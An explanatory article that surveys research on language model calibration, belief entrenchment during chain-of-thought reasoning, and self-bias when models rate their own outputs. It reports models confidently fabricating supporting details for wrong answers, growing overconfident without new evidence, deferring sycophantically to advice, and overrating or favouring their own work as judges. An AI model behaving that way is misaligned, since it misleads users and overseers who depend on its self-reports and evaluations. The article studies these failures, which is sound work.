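# Self-Reinforcing Confidence and the Entrenchment of Bias in Language Models

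## Confidence, bias and feedback in language models

A language model's confidence is self-reinforcing when it grows because of the model's own earlier output rather than new information. If that output was wrong or biased, the error or bias becomes entrenched, meaning that it gets stronger without any further evidence for it. This can happen at many points because developers now use a model's outputs, and its apparent confidence in them, to choose among answers, grade other answers and train the next model.

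### How a model produces an answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities. If x is the question and y₁, y₂, … y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

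p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for every later token, so a poor early choice changes the probabilities of all the tokens that follow.

A model's answer depends partly on how the software picks each token. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a 60% probability and "Canberra" 40% as the capital of Australia. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, produces "Sydney" every time. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so "Canberra" appears in about four answers out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more likely tokens. The model is the same in both cases, but the greedy answers don't show that it gave "Canberra" a 40% probability.

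Sampling does not guarantee variety, though. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10.

### Three ways to measure confidence

Confidence here means the probability a model gives an answer, and researchers read it off in three ways.

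Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The product of these probabilities shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the geometric mean is about 0.85. Researchers can also sample many answers to the same question and count how often they agree, or ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

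A model's token probabilities may be reliable when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Most users see only the words. Agreement among ten samples from one model is a much weaker check than agreement among ten people who looked the matter up separately. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers that chat-trained models had given with a probability of at least 95%, then drew ten fresh samples for each question. The new samples repeated the same invented name in 68.4% of cases.

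### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is separate from ability, since a model that is right only half the time is still perfectly calibrated if it has 50% confidence in every answer.

Take a model that answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it gives 90% confidence and gets 35 right, which is 70%. On the other 50 it gives 60% confidence and gets 30 right, which is exactly what it should. The standard summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each band:

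ECE = (50/100) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (50/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

A perfect ECE is zero, but a model can score close to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, which doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The model above scores 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every answer 50% confidence. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

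### What happens after pretraining

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. This stage, pretraining, tends to leave the model fairly well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. If the model systematically put too much probability on the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training would already have made that adjustment.

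Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable, much as in pretraining.

Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Its usual form is

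P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a lead of one point means a predicted 73% preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well.

Left alone, this would push the assistant towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the assistant as it stood before this step. Training maximises

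average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and β sets the price. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. Say the reference model gives answer A 40% and answer B 60%, and A scores one point higher. With β = 1, A rises to 64%. With β = 0.1 it rises above 99.9%. A modest preference can become near-certainty if the penalty is weak enough.

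For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an external check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests.

### How post-training disturbs calibration

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before and after post-training. Post-training made all six more accurate but worse calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.040 to 0.137 for Qwen3 30B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

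The change is starker on questions about obscure facts. Huang and colleagues tested five pairs of base and post-trained models on 22,267 questions and counted the wrong answers to which a model assigned a probability of at least 95%. Post-training increased the number of these errors by a factor of 10 to 35, with Qwen3-8B going from 50 to 1,768. The chat format alone does not explain the increase, because three of the chat-trained models still made about 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions when given the same bare prompts.

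Within post-training, reinforcement learning seems to harm calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), models had an average expected calibration error of 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning applied after reinforcement learning could restore calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration worsened even as its reasoning improved. Fine-tuning probably contributes to the problem too, since Huang and colleagues found that it narrows the range of answers before preference training increases the leading answers' margins over the rest.

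*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a right-or-wrong reward gives a correct answer the same score at 51% confidence as at 99%. So once training has raised a model's confidence, the reward does nothing to lower it.

Kalai and colleagues make the related argument that most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better however small p is. Developers choose data, methods and models by their scores on such tests, and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain.

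They propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability p of being right is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told four leading models of late 2025 the scoring rule and tested them on 4,326 factual questions. At stakes equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without further help, which is worse than if they had never answered.

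This argument proves that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker under right-or-wrong grading, but it does not show how much of any particular model's overconfidence came from that grading. It also concerns only whether a model answers, not what percentage it attaches to the answer. Still, the negative scores suggest that models keep guessing when the grading rules change.

### Calibration in 2026

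In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. Removing problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs.

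| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than assigning 50% to every problem. The estimates were still useful for ranking, since the model did better on the problems it rated more highly (AUROC 0.714). The design probably exaggerates the gap between the estimates and the results somewhat, because the model picked the problems by its own estimates, and this favors estimates that were too high.

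At least some models are better calibrated on more ordinary tasks. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), the stated confidence of three Claude models on text-labelling tasks had a median ECE of 0.066 to 0.075. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them designed to be unknowable. The best two models had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Language models are overconfident often enough to worry about, but the degree depends heavily on the model and the task.

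### Three senses of bias

Bias means a systematic lean in a model's outputs, and the word covers three rather different things.

One is factual error that consistently leans in the same direction. Some of it starts in pretraining, even when the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

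Bias can also take the form of a political or social lean. Hu and colleagues describe models that answer survey questions on politics and morality with almost no variation, as though everyone agreed. They also report that models disproportionately recommend historically Black colleges to users whose messages imply that they are Black. Such a pattern can be a problem even if no single recommendation is false.

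The remaining sense of "bias" is a preference for a certain style of answer. Annotators often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and reward models inherit that preference, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains.

Hu and colleagues propose treating many such failures as kinds of miscalibration, in which the range of answers a model produces differs from the range it ought to produce. This is helpful, but the right range is much easier to determine for facts, where an encyclopedia or a proof checker can show that an answer is wrong. For a political lean, somebody must first decide whose opinions the model should match, and for style there may be little to go on beyond what people like. Political and stylistic leans are therefore harder to correct from outside once they have begun to grow.

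### When an output returns as evidence

A self-reinforcing loop is a process in which a model's output is fed back to the same model or its successors and treated as independent evidence. The harm comes from treating the output as independent, and basic probability theory can quantify it.

Suppose a model is 70% confident in an answer, which is odds of 7 to 3. If a separate witness who is right 70% of the time gives the same answer, that justifies multiplying the odds by 7/3, to 49 to 9, or about 84%. A second such witness would raise the figure to about 93%. If the model's own answer is instead copied back to it twice, its confidence should stay at 70%, because the copies would look the same whether the answer was true or false. A process that counts the copies as witnesses would still raise it to about 93%.

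Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. When a model reworks a calculation by another route, the result provides some new evidence, because the second attempt could have given a different answer. The error is to treat the attempts as more independent than they are. Models seem prone to a similar error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers labelled as either the model's own or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answers were labelled as the model's own, depending on how they measured it.

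Loops can close in several places:

- within one line of reasoning, where an early answer becomes part of the text that shapes the rest;
- in a model's ratings of its own work;
- in training on the model's own confidence, which moves probability towards answers it already favours (sharpening);
- in training on human approval, where people's liking for agreement can teach a model to agree with them (sycophancy);
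- in groups of models that treat one another's answers as separate votes;
- in training data, when one model's text goes into the next model;
- through users, who may adopt a model's view and repeat it back, in the extreme until contrary evidence no longer shifts the shared belief (lock-in).

A self-reinforcing loop can strengthen true beliefs as well as false ones. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same loop as a way to improve models, an "iterative, self-reinforcing process" in which earlier outputs supply the training signal for later rounds. Its definition allows for outside checkers, which can add information the model lacked. Suppose there is no such check, and a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 70 right. If the loop raises its confidence to 93% without changing any answers, it strengthens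 70 true beliefs and 30 false ones. Accuracy stays at 70%, while the calibration error rises from zero to 0.23.

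## How a model holds on to its first answer while reasoning

Developers often have a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought. Because each step feeds into the next, an early guess can shape the steps that should test it.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of how models defend a wrong first answer. The researchers built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then supported the answer with at least one more false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models evidently had the knowledge to avoid many of these mistakes, but made them to support an answer they had already given.

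Both models are long out of date, but small recent models show something similar. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compared neighbouring factual claims in long answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. In the largest the ratio was 2.85. Some of this only means that a model that doesn't know a topic gets many things wrong about it. Among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, where the model knew at least part of the topic, the ratio still rose with size, from 1.08 to 1.71. (A ratio can also rise because larger models make fewer errors after a true claim, so it doesn't follow that they make more errors overall.)

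An early belief can do its work in two places. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) splits the probability of a chain of reasoning R and an answer A to a question Q into

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The belief can affect which arguments the model writes down, and also what the model concludes from them.

This bias is hard to show in any single case, because a model that sticks to its first answer may be right. A statistical test needs a standard for how beliefs should change, and probability theory provides one.

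### Why a rational change of mind is unpredictable

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill an 80% chance of passing and is about to consult a source who is right 75% of the time. The source will predict passage with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and the forecaster's belief should then rise to 0.923. With probability 0.35 the source will predict failure, and the belief should fall to 0.571. On average the forecaster ends up at

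0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.571 = 0.80

which is where the forecaster began. This holds for any rational reasoner and any evidence. A forecaster who expected the next piece of news to raise the estimate, on average, would already have a reason to raise it now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale: its expected next value is its present value.

Only the average change has to be unpredictable. In the example, a rise is more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger, so the two cancel on average. The size of a change can also be predictable, as Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. Someone who has already seen most of the evidence can expect the next update to be small.

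### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. Over many questions, they record a model's belief b before a reasoning step and the change Δb during the step. Then they fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, M. The standard formula for such a slope is

M = Cov(Δb, b) / Var(b)

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. For a rational reasoner the average change is zero whatever the starting belief, so the averages of Δb and of b × Δb are both zero. The covariance is the average of b × Δb minus the product of the separate averages of b and Δb. It is therefore zero too, and so is M.

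A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means the opposite, as happens when a reasoner overreacts to new information.

If the score is 0.1, two questions with prior beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 differ in expected change by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06 per reasoning step. If the line crosses zero at a belief of 0.5, the higher belief rises by 0.03 on average and the lower one falls by 0.03. If the same slope held for five steps, a belief of 0.8 would drift to about 0.98 with no new evidence.

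A score of zero doesn't prove that a model reasons well. A model whose beliefs never changed would also score zero, because Δb would always be zero.

### The experiment

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models (R1 and V3) and two versions of Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick) on three kinds of question:

- forecasts of real events, from the forecasting site Metaculus and the betting market Polymarket;
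- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view they hold and invite others to argue against it;
- decisions on whether ICLR, a machine learning conference, should accept a paper, given its abstract and the reviewers' arguments.

In one condition the models reasoned step by step, and in another each debated a copy of itself. Each model did both in three ways: with no special instructions, with a prompt to consider that it might be wrong, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief.

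GPT-4o then judged the steps, giving each a probability. The researchers used these ratings instead of the models' token probabilities or self-reported confidence, which are often poorly calibrated. Other models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78. Ratings from two people, who each covered about 20 problems, correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72.

### Results

With chain-of-thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, 48 of them significantly so. The three negative scores all occurred on conference papers when the model was prompted to argue only for its existing belief. This is odd, since that prompt ought to produce the most entrenchment.

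| Questions | Mean score, chain-of-thought | Positive scores, chain-of-thought | Mean score, debate | Positive scores, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | −0.010 | 6 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 17 of 18 |
| ICLR papers | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 18 of 18 |

The chain-of-thought mean for ICLR papers counts the three negative scores as positive. With the correct signs, the mean is about 0.057, so r/ChangeMyView is more clearly the worst case. That is worrying because nobody can look up the right answer to a dispute about values.

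Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. The mean score was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. In forecasting, nearly all of the average improvement with the prompt came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other five models averaged about 0.021 with the prompt and 0.022 without it.

The debate results are weaker and less consistent. He and colleagues conclude from a regression across all set-ups that debate reduces entrenchment. The forecasting results fit that conclusion, since none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. On ICLR papers, though, the debate scores were higher on average than the chain-of-thought scores, and 11 of the 18 were significantly positive. Having a model argue against itself may help with some questions, but these results don't show that it helps in general.

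DeepSeek R1 was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the other five models. It was also the only one that its developers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. That training may explain the difference, but He and colleagues did not study the question systematically.

Set-ups with more entrenchment, meaning Martingale Scores further from zero, also tended to make worse forecasts, with higher Brier scores (larger squared errors). When the Martingale Score was near zero, chain-of-thought forecasts had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. When it was 0.04, their Brier scores were worse than 0.25. A modest drift in confidence can do this much damage. A forecaster who says 70% and is right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.21. If their confidence drifts to 90% while their accuracy stays the same, the score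 rises to 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

The researchers controlled for model, prompt and type of question, but this is still a correlation between set-ups. They found no such link for ICLR papers. On average, reasoning did move beliefs slightly closer to the truth.

### Could the measurement produce the positive scores?

Random error is the obvious suspect, but it works in the wrong direction. If the judge happens to rate the starting belief too high, the change that follows looks too low, which pushes the slope down. Akke and colleagues, who credit Claude Opus 4.8 with spotting the problem during a bug search, worked out the size of the effect. For a rational reasoner, the measured slope tends towards

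−σ² / (Var(b) + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the error has one of 0.05, a perfectly rational reasoner scores about −0.04. In the researchers' own simulation, an ideal reasoner scored −0.035 before they corrected for the error and 0.002 afterwards. So independent random error can't explain the positive scores, and may have hidden some of the entrenchment.

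Hindsight is harder to dismiss. The judge saw the whole chain at once, with instructions to rate each step only on what came up to that point. Suppose later text leaks into its earlier ratings, so that each starting belief shifts a fraction h of the way towards the next one. Even a rational reasoner would then get a slope of roughly

h × (1 − h) × Var(Δb) / Var(b)

If h is 0.2, changes are about 0.1 per step and the spread of beliefs is the same as before, the leak would add about 0.025 to the score. That would account for much of the average forecasting score but only about a quarter of the r/ChangeMyView score. Nobody knows the actual value of h. Showing the judge one step at a time would largely remove the leak.

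The judge also gave its own assessment as an "independent third-party observer", so the score measures how much the text would persuade GPT-4o.

The way people and models tend to write could also make the score positive by itself. An answer may open with "there are arguments on both sides" and state its conclusion plainly three paragraphs later. If the model leaned towards that conclusion all along, its belief didn't change, but the judge's ratings would still move in the direction of the initial lean.

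There is some evidence that models settle on a decision early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of reasoning models. It could predict whether a model would use an outside tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the internal activity to reverse the decision, behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

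*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on MMLU, whose questions are fairly easy, researchers could read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS from the models' internal activity almost as soon as reasoning began. On harder science questions, the answer became readable only gradually, which suggests that the reasoning helped determine it. Even an answer that is readable early may not be a settled decision, as *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out.

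He and colleagues have a partial defence, since they set out to measure only the beliefs a model expresses. A user who sees a model express more and more confidence in an answer without new evidence may be misled, whatever is happening inside the model.

Plainer wording also doesn't explain cases in which a model invents its evidence. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, trying to recall when a researcher had received an honour. The model made up supporting details as it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was the wrong date.

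### Other evidence on longer reasoning

Some experiments measure confidence without a judge. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, at many points while it worked on visual mathematics problems. Each time, they computed the probability the model gave to the answer it would eventually choose. A rise was expected because they were tracking the model's final answer. But the probability rose at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong, so the extra confidence was little help in spotting errors.

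*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) varied the limit on how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to reason when judging how confident experts were in scientific claims. On statements from the UN's climate panel, the model's overconfidence grew from 6 to 21.3 percentage points as the limit rose from 0 to 384 tokens. On cancer risk assessments, it grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points by 320 tokens.

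Longer reasoning doesn't always inflate confidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that on problems with many valid solutions, models with longer chains of reasoning were less confident and better calibrated. One plausible reason is that a model searching for more solutions keeps finding ones it had missed, which may not happen when it looks for reasons to believe a single answer.

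In mathematics, researchers can check directly whether later reasoning changes an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a possible answer appeared. Over 90% of the passages between one such answer and the next either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, everything after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

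A high rate of confirmation is partly expected, since a model that gets the answer right the first time should confirm it. The small number of corrections is better evidence of a problem. The extra checking still helps in training. When Kang and colleagues trained two other models on solutions that contained more of it, accuracy rose by about 4 points, almost entirely because the models' first answers improved.

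### Newer models, and models that receive evidence

The six models in the original experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. The most similar later measurement, by Akke and colleagues, suggests the opposite. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 choose chemistry and biology experiments, and supplied the results after each round. They used a judge model to estimate from the reasoning which ingredients or settings each model currently favored.

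After the correction for random error, the Martingale Score was negative at every step. A separate statistic, which checks whether beliefs move further than the reduction in uncertainty justifies, also showed overreaction. The researchers found the same pattern in beliefs they inferred from the experiments the models chose, which makes it less likely that the judge caused the result. The models' beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as in later rounds.

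This doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because in the original experiment the model had all its information at the start and only reasoned about it, while here new data kept arriving. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) also found that Qwen3-32B overreacted to incoming data when forecasting a series of numbers. After the model revised a forecast upwards, the new forecast tended to be too high.

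Some results do not fit neatly into this division. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models discounted weak evidence that arrived late and contradicted stronger evidence they had already received. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applied a different martingale test to a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning on mathematics and science questions and found violations mainly in the first few steps. If this pattern is typical, it would be wrong to multiply a per-step score over a long chain, as in the five-step example above.

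### Overvaluing an answer and overreacting to contradiction

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) give the most direct explanation of how a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. Then they asked again, sometimes showing the model its original answer and sometimes hiding it. They also gave it advice from a second, fictitious model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, along with an accuracy figure for that adviser.

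Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its original answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. It never changed its answer when the original was shown and no advice was given. Showing the original answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it added no new information about the city in the question.

Yet the same model gave far too much weight to disagreement. When its original answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, and the model switched answers 85% of the time. Supporting advice moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as the rule prescribes. The researchers suggest that training on human approval may have made models defer too much to advice, though they did not test this.

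Both effects can hold at once because they are separate errors that push in opposite directions. If the model starts with 75% confidence and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers the confidence to about 56%, a fall of 19 points. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma, with its original answer in view, overweighted contrary advice by a factor of about two, which makes the fall roughly 38 points. Seeing its own answer adds back 21 points, which leaves the model at about 58%, very close to the correct 56%. These figures are based on averages, so individual questions may differ, but they show how a model can look reasonable overall while making two large mistakes.

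The balance between sticking to a first answer and yielding to contradiction differs between models. Seeing its own answer also raised GPT-4o's confidence, by about 14 points, but the model still changed its answer 84% of the time after contrary advice, even with that first answer in view. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, changed its answer in 18.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and 42.6% when it couldn't.

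When the researchers replaced Gemma's answer to a trivial question about even numbers with a wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying the earlier text. Its tendency to keep an answer it could see depended on whose answer it appeared to be. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly found that models are more confident in an answer labelled as their own, although the size of the gap varied widely. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the gap was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B.

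The Gemma result also complicates the explanation Akke and colleagues offer for their own results, that models rely too heavily on whatever is already in their context. That would explain both entrenchment, when a model has only its own reasoning to read, and overreaction, when new data arrive. But Gemma's context was much the same whether the answer was attributed to Gemma or to another model, and Gemma resisted changing the answer only when it was labeled as its own. A chain of thought is entirely the model's own text, so nothing triggers overreaction unless something outside it disagrees.

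## How models rate their own outputs

Models tend to be more confident in an answer when it is attributed to them, so they may also grade their own outputs inaccurately. This matters because models often grade answers that they or closely related models produced.

A model acting as a judge may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or check an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria called a rubric. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and choose training data. They also use them for self-refinement, in which a model writes a draft, criticises it, revises it, and keeps whichever version it rates higher. If the model overlooks its own errors, they remain in each new version while its ratings go up.

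### Two statistics for self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this with two statistics. Both use the rating error xᵢ, which is the score a model is expected to give its own output i minus the output's true score. The bias is the average error:

Bias = (1/n) × Σ xᵢ

A positive bias means that the model overrates its own work. An average can hide a lopsided pattern, so the researchers added distance skewness:

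dSkew = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ − 2γ|

Both sums run over all pairs of outputs, and γ is the point around which the errors should be symmetric, here zero. The result is 0 if the errors are symmetric and 1 if they are identical and nonzero. Suppose a model underrates three translations by one point each and overrates a fourth by three points. Its bias is zero, but the sums come to 24 and 36, so its skewness is 1/3.

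Neither statistic looks at how the model rates anyone else's work. A judge that is generous to everybody would therefore also count as self-biased.

### What happened over repeated self-revision

Xu and colleagues had six models translate sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo and then revise their translations repeatedly. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA 2 7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, all now obsolete. Self-bias grew as the revisions went on. The researchers mostly used an automatic metric as the true score, but one person also rated 50 Yoruba translations from three of the models, on a 25-point scale:

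| Model | Bias at first | Bias after 10 revisions | Skewness at first | Skewness after 10 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The rater found no measurable improvement in the translations, although another automatic metric showed that they had become more fluent and easier to understand. GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes as one about healthy rats that had developed it. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated" but left the mistake. GPT-4's score for its translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

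Self-revision helped with some tasks. When asked to write a text using about 30 given words, GPT-3.5 included every word in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% of its texts after five rounds of revision. Its estimate of its own success rose much faster.

Some of the growth in bias would occur even if the models did not favour their own outputs. The procedure keeps a revision only if its rating goes up, so it tends to select drafts that the model happens to overrate. Suppose a model writes 11 equally good drafts and its ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest rating will be about 8 points too high on average, which is roughly the increase in Gemini's bias. The same inflation can occur when a model picks the best of several candidates, as in training on rewards it assigns itself. LLaMA 2 7B's bias was 8.75 with one candidate and 20.9 with 32.

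Selection can't explain the bias in the first drafts, though. The researchers also had three of the models paraphrase another system's translations. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but the models rated them as better, which selection can't explain either.

### Larger models and outside feedback

Bias levelled off after the fifth revision in the largest LLaMA 2 model (70B) but kept growing in the smaller 7B and 13B versions.

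Accurate outside feedback helped more. A separate model, InstructScore, compared each translation with a reference translation and gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. With this feedback, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved over five rounds. GPT-4 corrected the direction of the diabetes sentence in its first revision, and the human score rose from −11 to −1 by the second.

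The measured bias also fell, but partly by definition, since the ratings now came from InstructScore. The better translations are more convincing evidence, because they show that the models could fix many errors once they knew where to look. But InstructScore relied on a reference translation, which is rarely available when someone needs a translation.

### Do models recognise their own work?

One possible cause of self-preference is that models recognise their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

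To check whether fine-tuning itself was responsible, the researchers also trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or vowel counts. These models fell on the same line. The researchers say the correlation does not prove causation. Training a model to choose its own summary when asked "which is yours?" may also teach it to choose that summary when asked "which is better?"

On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled with their own name, even when the author labels were swapped. The labels made no clear difference on the other set or with Llama 2.

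*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports much stronger effects of names in 72 experiments on eight models. The researchers gave models lists of good and bad words and asked them to match each word with one of two model names. In ChatGPT's public interface, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Claude in 90% of its choices. Through the API, where the model often fails to identify itself, the figure was 51%. It rose to 91% when the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.4% when they told it that it was Claude. Telling a model that it was Kingo, an invented model, also led it to favour that name.

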